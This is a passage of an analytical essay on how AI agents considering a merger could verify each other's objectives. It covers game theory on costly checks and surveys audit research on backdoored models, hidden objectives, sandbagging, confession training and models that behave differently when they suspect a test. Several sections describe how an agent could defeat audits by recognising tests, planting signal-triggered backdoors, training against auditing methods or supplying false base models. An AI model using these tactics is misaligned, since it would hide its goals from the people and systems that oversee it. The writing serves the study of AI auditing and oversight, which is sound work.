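Let δ be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's expected payoff is 25(1 − δ) − 100δ if she trusts Bobble without checking and 25(1 − δ) − 7 if she checks. Checking saves her 100 whenever Bobble defects, so the two options are equally good when 100δ = 7, or δ = 7 per cent. If Bobble defected less often than this, she would never check.

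Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether Alice checks or not. It gets 150 from defecting if she trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. The two options are equally good for Bobble when Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and checks with probability 5/6.

With these probabilities, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Alice expects 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble expects 25, so both do better than if Alice walked out. Bobble robs her about 1.2 per cent of the time, when it defects and she doesn't check.

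An affordable check makes cooperation possible, but the two sides may still never cooperate, because walking out is also an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72 per cent of the time, Alice finds an honest assistant too rarely to recover the fee, so she walks out. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to become more honest.

### Why Alice does not check more when checks get cheaper

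If the fee falls from 7 to 1, Alice still checks five times out of six, because that figure depends only on Bobble's payoffs of 25 and 150. Bobble, however, now defects only 1 per cent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the price changes, the checker's behaviour stays the same and the other player's changes in proportion to the price, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

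Under the earlier decision rule, the chance of dishonesty was fixed, so a cheaper check only saved money. In the trust game, a cheaper check also makes the counterpart more honest.

The limits that follow are our own extension of the example. If the fee is c, Bobble defects with probability c/100, so Alice expects

25(1 − c/100) − c = 25 − 1.25c

This falls to zero at c = 20. At any higher fee, Alice walks out and cooperation ends.

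Bobble expects 25 at every fee below 20, so it has a strong reason to lower the fee from 30 to 19 but none to lower it from 19 to 5. An agent seeking a merger might likewise make itself just readable enough for its counterpart to go ahead, and leave the counterpart to pay for any further improvement.

### Checks that miss some cheats

The original model assumes that a check is always right. Suppose instead that it catches a defector only with probability d, and that honest assistants always pass. Even if Alice checks every time, Bobble expects 150(1 − d) from defecting, compared with 25 from cooperating. If d is below 5/6, or about 83 per cent, Bobble does better by defecting, so cooperation is impossible even if the check is free.

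If d is high enough, Bobble defects with probability c/(100d), and Alice expects 25 − 1.25c/d. Cooperation therefore also requires c to be at most 20d.

| Fee (c) | Defectors caught (d) | Bobble defects | Alice checks | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 83% | 23.75 |
| 7 | 100% | 7% | 83% | 16.25 |
| 15 | 100% | 15% | 83% | 6.25 |
| 7 | 90% | 7.8% | 93% | 15.3 |
| 15 | 90% | 16.7% | 93% | 4.2 |
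| 1 | 80% | no cooperation | no cooperation | 0 |

Alice does better with a check that costs 15 and catches 90 per cent of defectors than with one that costs 1 and catches 80 per cent. This supports the view that opacity keeps agents from merging. If trained networks are so hard to read that checks fall below the required detection rate, making the checks cheaper won't help.

The more tempting it is to cheat, the more cheats the check must catch. If honesty is worth g to the counterpart and successful cheating is worth t, the check must catch at least a fraction 1 − g/t of cheats. In the example this is 1 − 25/150, or about 83 per cent. If successful cheating were worth 1,000 instead of 150, it would be 97.5 per cent. Cheating in a merger could be that tempting, since each side hands over everything it has.

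Alice can lower the required detection rate by offering Bobble a larger share of the profit. Suppose that a check costs 7 and catches 82 per cent of defectors, which is too few if the profit is split evenly. If Alice offers Bobble 30 of the 50, the required rate falls to 80 per cent, and she can expect to earn about 9.8 instead of nothing. In a merger, giving the counterpart a larger bargaining share could make up for a weak check in the same way.

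### Older results on the value of commitment

Economists had already studied a similar problem in markets where one firm moves first. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a simple version. A leader chooses a moderate or a large output, and a follower then either produces a moderate amount or cuts back. With the leader's profit first, the outcomes are:

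| | Follower produces a moderate amount | Follower cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader produces a large amount, the follower cuts back, and the leader earns 7. If the follower cannot see it, the leader does better producing a moderate amount, whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also produces a moderate amount, so each earns 6. Committing visibly is therefore worth 1 to the leader.

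*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even slight noise in what the follower sees can destroy this advantage. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader has chosen a large output. It will dismiss any contrary report as an error and cut back anyway. The leader could then secretly choose a moderate output and earn 10. Since the follower can foresee this, the leader cannot make its commitment believable.

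*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) replaces the noise with a fee for observing the leader's choice. A follower that is already certain of that choice will not pay any fee, however small, to observe it. Once the leader knows that the follower won't observe its choice, it has no reason to keep its commitment. Likewise, Alice would stop checking Bobble if she were certain it was perfectly honest.

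Both results apply only when each side settles on a single action. Várdy also found that if the fee is low enough, an equilibrium in which the players randomise preserves the full value of commitment. If the fee in the example above is 0.1, we calculate that the leader produces a moderate amount 5 per cent of the time, the follower pays to look 75 per cent of the time, and the leader still earns 7 on average. As in the trust game, a lower fee would make the leader produce the moderate amount less often, but it would not make the follower look more often.

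Randomising doesn't always help. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) considers two pressure groups that can each spend any amount to win a favourable law. Whatever the leader, which spends first, believes about its rival, exactly one amount is best for it. It therefore never randomises, and its rival can work out the amount without looking. The rival won't pay even a small fee to look, so the leader gains nothing from committing first. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extended this result to many standard models of competition. The same could happen before a merger if a counterpart could depart from its stated objective by any degree and one degree was always best for it.

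But the follower still has a reason to look if something else makes it uncertain about the leader. Morgan and Várdy show this with tournaments, in which the follower observes a result that depends partly on luck. A long jumper may know how hard a rival will try and still want to see how far the rival jumped. In their model, the leader then keeps the full value of commitment if the price of observing is low enough. Training a neural network is arguably more like a long jump than a lobbying budget, because even an honest developer cannot be sure what objective training will produce. An agent would therefore have reason to check a counterpart even if it fully trusted the developer's intentions.

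Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that some uncertainty of this kind nearly always exists in practice. People are rarely certain of each other's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they are willing to pay something to observe what others do, which gives the leader a reason to commit. Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value if players are only boundedly rational, for instance if they usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

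Experiments support these replies. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in a laboratory experiment Morgan and Várdy published in 2004, the leader's advantage survived when observation costs were low and disappeared when they were high. In experiments on Bagwell's game, followers tended to ignore low levels of noise and act on what they saw, and leaders took advantage of this by committing. These subjects were human, however, and AI agents might reason more strictly.

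Agents considering a merger are usually unsure of each other's objectives, which is why they want to check them. The results on the fragility of commitment are therefore a weak reason to expect such agents not to merge. The results would matter more for two agents that were already almost certain of each other's objectives, because each might skip the check and give the other an opportunity to cheat.

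### Making the check automatic

A player can also avoid this trap by giving up the choice of whether to look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider a follower that automatically sees the leader's output with some fixed probability. If that probability is at least three quarters, the leader always produces a large amount because the follower might see it. The follower therefore already knows what the leader will do and learns nothing by looking.

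Alice could use the same method by having a machine that she cannot override make her check slightly more than five times out of six. Bobble would then do best by always cooperating. Alice would pay an average of about 5.8 in fees, and her expected payoff would be 19.2, compared with 16.25 when she decides for herself whether to check. Two agents might build such a machine together before they negotiate, although each would have to verify that the other could not switch it off.

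### When checking backfires

Kovařík and colleagues identify a class of games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player being checked could publicly bind itself to one move. The trust game is an example, since Alice would trust a company that had bound itself to cooperate. In these games, except those with certain kinds of ties between payoffs, a low enough fee for checking always creates an equilibrium with checking that both players prefer to any equilibrium without it.

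Outside this class, checks can be useless or harmful. Working out whether checking can help in an arbitrary game is co-NP-hard, so any general method would probably take impractically long for large games. If the cost of checking is small and no two payoffs happen to be equal, the calculation is usually quick.

The ability to check can harm the agent that has it, even if checking is free and voluntary. In one of the paper's examples, Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. With Alice's payoff first, the outcomes are:

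| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without checks, Bob chooses left, which is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice responds with down and gets 2, while Bob gets 1. If Alice can check, Bob can choose right, expecting her to see this and respond with up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. The original outcome can still occur if checking is free, but not if someone pays Alice to check.

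The same could happen when agents bargain over shares in a merger. An agent whose program others can read could commit to an aggressive demand, knowing that they would see it and might give in. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain the general point using their two firms. The follower does worse when it can see the leader's output because the leader knows it can see, not because the extra knowledge itself is harmful.

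In the launch site game, letting A check B's move has a similar effect. If someone paid A to check, it would always check. B would then claim the site, A would see this and leave it alone, and B would get 4 while A got 2. That is less than the 3 each agent would expect from a fair coin toss, but more than the 4/3 each would expect if they chose independently, randomizing so that the other was indifferent between claiming the site and leaving it. Whether A benefits from checking therefore depends on which outcome the agents would otherwise have reached.

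Checking can also harm both sides. In another of the paper's examples, Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would be worth 100 to each. Bob would keep his profits in an account protected by a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. If Alice guessed it, she would end up with 200 and Bob with −10, but a wrong guess would send her to jail. Without checks, she doesn't try, and the business succeeds. But if she can easily simulate Bob, she can learn which password he will choose, so Bob turns down the business and neither earns the 100.

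Inspections before a merger carry the same danger because they expose secrets as well as intentions. A narrower inspection would expose less but might also miss more cheating.

In some games, both players do best when the fee for checking is neither very low nor very high. Kovařík and colleagues construct such a game, in which the deal is unfair to the checker if it never checks and unfair to the other player if it always checks. Either player can refuse to take part, so both can gain only if there is a fee for checking and the checker can afford it.

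### Counterparts that randomise

A perfect copy of an agent may not show what the original will do, because the original may decide using a random number that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies checks that reveal the probability of each action but not which action the agent will take.

In a slightly different trust game, Bob sends a robot to act for him. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, each player gains 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. A check costs 2.

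In this game, the check is useless. Suppose Bob considers sending a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after checking. He can keep lowering the figure until it reaches 100/120, or about 83 per cent, where Alice's expected gain from trusting the robot is zero. The fee does not stop him earlier, because Alice has already paid it when she decides whether to trust the robot. Since she would never recover the fee from such a robot, she walks out without checking, as she would have done if she could not check.

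Alice could prevent this if she could bind herself to reject any robot that cooperated less than, say, 95 per cent of the time. Both papers exclude such threats by assuming that she does whatever is best for her once she knows the result. A jointly built machine that carried out her acceptance rule could make the threat believable.

The check also becomes useful if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gains each of them 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. She then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 per cent. Bob usually does best with a robot that cooperates just that often, because if it cooperated less, Alice would not trust it fully and he would lose the larger gains of full trust.

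In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88 per cent robot and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice either checks before deciding or gives partial trust without checking. With a fee of 2, we calculate that Bob sends the defecting robot 8 per cent of the time and Alice checks 31 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17.2. Agents therefore have a reason to use an option between a full merger and no deal, such as a limited joint project. This works only if the robot doesn't know how far Alice has trusted it.

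Checking can also help when agents must coordinate as well as trust each other. For example, Alice and Bob might each prefer a different one of two projects, but have to choose the same one before either can cheat. A check then tells Alice which project Bob's robot has chosen, which is useful even if she learns nothing unexpected about the robot's honesty.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that such checks cannot create an equilibrium that both players prefer if the counterpart sees the checker's move before choosing its own. The proof assumes that the counterpart never picks a response when another would be better for both players. The result suggests that an agent should be wary of relying on an earlier check and handing over its resources first, unless the successor's program protects it if the other side doesn't hand over its own.

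Unpredictability sometimes helps. In the password example, Bob could protect his account with a randomly generated password that Alice's simulation could not reproduce, so she could check whether he was honest without being able to rob him. Which kind of simulation is better therefore depends on whether the counterpart's secrets protect it from theft or help it cheat.

### From the trust game to a merger

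In the trust game, only Alice checks, but in a merger both sides can cheat and both may need to check. To see how much this matters, suppose that two agents play a symmetrical version of our own game. Each gets 25 if both are honest. If one cheats and the other is honest but doesn't check, the cheat gets 150 and the honest agent loses 100. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each agent decides without seeing the other's choice.

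With a fee of 7, each agent has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, about an 82 per cent chance of being honest and checking, and about an 11 per cent chance of being honest and trusting without checking. Each agent's expected payoff is 16.25. Cooperation again ends at a fee of 20, but the cost of checking now reduces both agents' gains.

Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a counterpart might supply false source code or change its program after sharing it. Joint construction is meant to prevent both. Even a faithful simulation covers only the situations the inspector sets up, so a check that predicts behaviour in them perfectly could still miss most false objectives.

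The assumption that the agent cannot recognise a test is perhaps the hardest to satisfy. An assistant that recognised every test could cooperate whenever Alice checked and steal whenever she didn't, so she would learn nothing from checking. If it recognised only some tests, the detection rate would equal the share it failed to recognise. With the original payoffs, cooperation would be possible only if the assistant recognised at most one test in six, even if the tests were free and otherwise perfect. If the payoff from cheating were 1,000 instead of 150, the limit would be one in forty. Kovařík and colleagues expect convincing simulations to become harder to build as AI agents become more capable and the situations more complicated.

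## Whether an agent's objective can be found in its behaviour or weights

In the trust game, Alice's check shows whether Bobble's assistant will cooperate in one deal. An agent considering a merger has to identify its counterpart's objective, which is harder because quite different objectives can lead to the same behaviour, and a trained network's weights do not show which one it has.

### Objectives that fit the same behaviour

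Imagine an AI that receives steel and can make either staples or paperclips. It always makes staples. At least three explanations fit everything it does:

| Explanation | Score for staples | Score for paperclips | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants staples | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| It wants to avoid staples | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Makes staples whatever the scores |

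The choice of explanation matters in a merger because a successor that relied on the explanation in the top row would make staples on this AI's behalf, while one that relied on the middle row would avoid making them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as an objective plus a planner, which turns the objective into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any objective, some planner produces that behaviour from that objective, because a planner can ignore the objective it is given. Watching the agent for longer does not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

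Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the objective and the planner. By this measure, all three explanations in the table are very simple, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of an agent with particular goals and weaknesses would probably be longer. Even if an observer had the true account, reversing both the objective and the planner would produce another account of about the same length that fits equally well but has the opposite objective. This part of the argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

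If we assume nothing about how the agent chooses actions to pursue its objective, then for any plan a successor follows, some objective that fits the agent's behaviour makes that plan at least half as bad as the worst plan available.

The solution is to assume something about how the agent chooses. People do this constantly, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions because they often agree about who is being irrational. An auditor could assume that an advanced AI is competent, which rules out the lower two rows of the table. That assumption is more reasonable for a very capable AI than for the fallible humans their paper is about.

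Even when an agent is competent, its behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its objective. Behaviour does not reveal the scale an agent uses, as in the earlier example of two agents combining their scores. A competent AI that wanted paperclips might also make staples throughout an audit if it expected to gain by hiding its objective. Observing a competent agent in many environments would normally narrow down what it wants, but only if it is pursuing its real objective there rather than trying to impress the observer.

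### Identical code with different goals

Readable code can be ambiguous too. Suppose two copies of a program contain the instruction "increase the resources I control". They will compete for the same resources, because "I" refers to a different machine in each. Two copies of an AI that learns from rewards conflict in a similar way, since each tries to increase its own reward.

If an agent copied an instruction such as "I should gather resources for myself" into a successor, "I" would refer to the successor, which would gather resources for itself. The agents would need to replace "I" with a description of whoever was meant to benefit. An auditor may not be able to tell whether a trained network's objective contains anything like an "I", so testing a copy in a laboratory could mislead the auditor about what the original would pursue in its own surroundings.

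### When a few questions are enough

An auditor who knows what form an agent's objective takes has a much better chance of verifying it. In 2021, the roboticist Daniel Brown and colleagues studied how to test whether a robot's values match a person's. They found conditions under which a fixed number of questions is enough to establish this for an infinite set of environments. In the main case, the robot chooses rationally and its objective is a weighted sum of features that the tester already knows.

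Suppose that A cares only about tons of staples and tons of paperclips, and says that it values staples twice as much. B can test this claim with just two questions. It asks whether A would prefer 10 tons of staples or 19 tons of paperclips, and then whether it would prefer 10 tons of staples or 21 tons of paperclips. If A chooses the staples the first time and the paperclips the second, a ton of staples is worth between 1.9 and 2.1 times as much to it as a ton of paperclips.

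The test works only if A answers as it would act. An agent that lied about the ratio could easily give matching answers. B would also have to know that A cared about nothing else, which is usually what an auditor of a trained network is trying to find out.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

In some cases, access to a model's weights provably does not give an auditor the great advantage it seems to. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how someone who trains a model can plant an undetectable backdoor that changes the model's output on inputs carrying a secret signal.

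"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a theorem about testers who can query a model but not look inside it. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can put a backdoor in any model such that no efficient tester of this kind has a realistic chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

Another theorem covers a tester who has the complete weights and the training data. It applies to networks trained by a particular method that sets part of the network at random. If a certain problem about finding patterns in noisy data is too hard for any efficient algorithm, as cryptographers believe but have not proved, then no efficient test can tell a network with the backdoor from an honestly trained one.

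The second theorem refutes the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent could always find out what a network does by studying its weights. In the earlier formula for the detection rate, k, the detection effort needed to offset one unit of hiding effort, would be enormous in the case the theorem describes. Large language models are not trained by the method in the theorem, so it does not show that they can hide objectives this well. It also does not cover objectives that emerge by accident.

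Backdoors threaten the plan in which each agent gives the successor the part of its network that scores outcomes. A's part could score plans as expected until it received the secret signal, and then give the highest score to whatever A really wanted. A would no longer exist to send the signal, but it could have left a simple program elsewhere to send it.

B may be able to defend itself without finding the backdoor. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some simple kinds of learning problem, a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. It is unclear whether anything similar would work for an objective as complicated as an advanced agent's.

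### Whether there is one objective to find

A trained network might not have a single objective. It could have many conflicting habits, and then a merger would have no definite objective to combine.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. They put each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and recorded how often the model chose each option. They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model should prefer x to y with probability

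P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average scores differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted scores correctly predicted 92 per cent of the GPT-4o comparisons that the researchers had held back, against about 50 per cent for a program that answered at random. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples. More capable models fitted a utility function better, and their scores for lotteries came closer to the expected value of the prizes. The method needs fairly few comparisons, by default about 9,000 for 500 outcomes, out of nearly 125,000 possible pairs.

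These results weaken Ngo's objection that nobody could write down a network's goals, since an observer may be able to estimate a utility function that the network never outputs. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple predictor, to estimate the utility scores from a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on a small model, but on a 70-billion-parameter model it was nearly as accurate as the scores fitted directly to the model's choices. This gives some support to Dai's idea that the part of a network that scores outcomes could be isolated.

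But all the scores come from answers to hypothetical questions. A counterpart could answer coherently as if it had a different objective. The probe would not expose this, because it is trained on the same answers and learns whatever predicts what the model will say. The format may also exaggerate how definite the preferences are, since a model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot say that the question makes no sense to it. Even if the answers are honest, a score of 92 per cent may not be enough for a merger. A powerful successor would search for outcomes that the estimate rates very highly, and it might find them mostly where the estimate is wrong.

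### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Experiments on alignment audits avoid the philosophical problem of what a model really wants by training it to hide a particular objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Those three could study the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

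The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it provides little evidence about how often such audits succeed. The training data also helped greatly, and a counterpart with something to hide would be reluctant to supply it.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

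The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess matched that behaviour.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
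| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Varied openings that the model's answer must continue | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each used a second AI to produce many different prompts and did not look inside the model. When the auditor had to come up with the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than conversation. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

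How the models were trained made a large difference to the audits. Across all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and for those models no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. A counterpart preparing for a merger could train itself in a similar way.

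Repeating the same audit may not help much, because a method that misses a behaviour once may keep missing it. Conversation alone found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but on one model it found scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Two of the other tools found that scepticism in 15 of 16 audits. Five repeated audits may therefore find fewer than the roughly 89 per cent of behaviours expected if each audit had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success. An auditor would do better to use several methods than to repeat one.

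Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces inside a model. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest auditor now available, and it sometimes failed because it used good evidence poorly. One tool revealed that a model was focusing on the format of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

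### Ten guesses and a yes-or-no answer

An agent considering a merger needs to know whether its counterpart's stated objective is false, but the AuditBench figures don't measure how reliably an auditor can detect this. The auditor always made ten guesses, most of which had to be wrong, and every model it examined had a hidden behaviour. The results therefore cannot show how often the auditor would wrongly flag an honest model.

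False accusations can block mergers with honest agents and raise the share of liars among the counterparts that pass a check. Suppose that one counterpart in five lies, and that a check catches 58 per cent of liars but also flags 40 per cent of honest agents. Of every hundred counterparts, 48 honest ones and about 8 liars pass, so about 15 per cent of those that pass are liars. If the same check never flagged an honest agent, that share would be about 9.5 per cent, and 32 more mergers with honest agents could go ahead.

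The true detection rate could also be higher than AuditBench suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that testing a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. B might notice that A's behaviour does not fit its stated objective without identifying its real one. But if the two objectives lead to different behaviour only in rare situations, B still has to think of those situations.

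*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a yes-or-no check, in this case for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. This matters directly to two agents negotiating a merger, because an agent that hides its abilities could also hide how well it can cheat.

One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. They could question the models, examine their internals, and compare them with a weaker model they knew to be honest.

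The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and the ability to retrain the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

The sandbaggers, models that deliberately underperformed, had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. A probe for deception identified one of them, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered it. The most successful method, training a model on a single correct answer, always restored a sandbagger's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

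A developer can use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether it was there. It is less attractive in a merger, because retraining the other agent's network might change the objective that the successor is supposed to pursue.

Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a detection rate, since they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game. But the experiment resembles a merger in an important respect, because skilled opponents designed the models to fool the auditors.

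### Comparing a model with its relatives

Several newer methods identify how a model differs from similar ones. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions with those of its base model, the version before the final training, on the same ordinary text. The method records which next words the final training made more likely. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give more probability to "cake" even in unrelated passages. On models with planted biases, the method found words related to about a third of the biases without anyone searching for those biases specifically.

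Comparing A with its base model requires a trustworthy base model. If A gave its base model the objective of making paperclips and then trained it to be polite, the comparison would reveal only the politeness. B would need evidence that the base model dates from before A acquired its objective.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test a model for a suspected behaviour by training it on blatant examples while letting only a small fraction of its trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up faster than one that does not.

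They tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of trick prompt failed to distinguish these models from honest ones, but training 5 per cent of the weights separated each model from its honest counterpart. The method also separated seven smaller AuditBench models from their common starting point, although all seven had the stronger training against confession.

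The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says that it has run code when it has not. When the researchers trained only 5 per cent of the numbers, the model showed this behaviour at 64 per cent of the level that full training produced. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But the auditor must first suspect the right kind of behaviour and have something to compare it with, and Kane and colleagues have not yet tested the method against other methods in a realistic audit.

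An auditor may sometimes be able to use its own base model to detect a hidden objective. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should behave helpfully. He then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. A base model calculated how likely an assistant with this secret wish would be to give each remaining answer, and how likely an ordinary assistant would be to give it.

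A single answer provided little evidence, but the method became more accurate with more answers. With 30 answers, it ranked a set from the secretly harmful model above a set from the ordinary one 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, when simply asked which assistant had written the answers, scored 48 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The method worked nearly as well with a base model from a different family as with the model's own. However, the model's harmful wish came from an instruction, and the auditor had to supply a description of that wish. An agent facing an unknown objective would not know which descriptions to try.

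Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model's internals with those of four other models, so they don't need a base model. They first build a catalogue of patterns that the four share, then examine whatever in the new model the catalogue does not cover. They planted three eccentric objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand and defending Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion. In all six cases, the planted objective was the pattern that stood out most in the part the catalogue did not cover.

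A successful comparison depends on the models having a lot in common. The catalogue left 59 per cent of the variation in one new model's internal activity unexplained, and 73 per cent in the other's, even though both were ordinary language models of similar size. It might leave so much unexplained in an agent with a very different design that the agent's objective no longer stood out. These methods are therefore most promising for closely related agents, which would already be the easiest to verify.

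### Training an agent to confess

If B can retrain a copy of A, it could try to make the copy more honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave it tasks with a second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights or sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that objective secret.

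The original model always denied having a secret objective. After the training, its confessions could be used to tell runs with a secret objective from runs without one. The model's score rose from 0 to 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It confessed falsely in at most 1 per cent of cases. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

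This is the yes-or-no result that a merger needs, but the conditions were easier than they would be in a merger. The secret objective was in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A network may have no comparable access to an objective that training has built into its weights, so even an honest network might be unable to report it. The model had also not been trained to resist this method, whereas a counterpart that expected the test might have been.

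### Models that suspect a test

An audit can also fail because the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in a pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026), concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

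The model's ability to tell tests from real work depends on how much more often it suspects a test when there is one, which the 96 per cent figure alone does not measure. If it were equally suspicious during real work, its suspicion would not help it to cheat only when nobody was checking. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then behave well nearly all the time.

Good test design can keep that difference small. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI laboratory for their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling these realistic tests from real use.

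Newer models appear to act more often on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated Anthropic study of its models' internal activity during audits. The study linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A dishonest agent that recognised 43 per cent of tests and behaved perfectly in all of those would far exceed the limit of one in six at which cooperation ended in the trust game.

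In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. An auditor who used only obvious tests would therefore have underestimated the rate by a factor of about five. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 per cent of the time without it and 53 per cent with it. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

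### Auditing a rival

In most of these experiments, the audited model is no more capable than the auditor and has no plan to defeat it. In a merger, the counterpart may be just as capable as the auditor and may have studied every known auditing method. It could train against those methods until none of them worked, as the AuditBench models were trained against attempts to make them confess. It might also supply a false base model or false training records.

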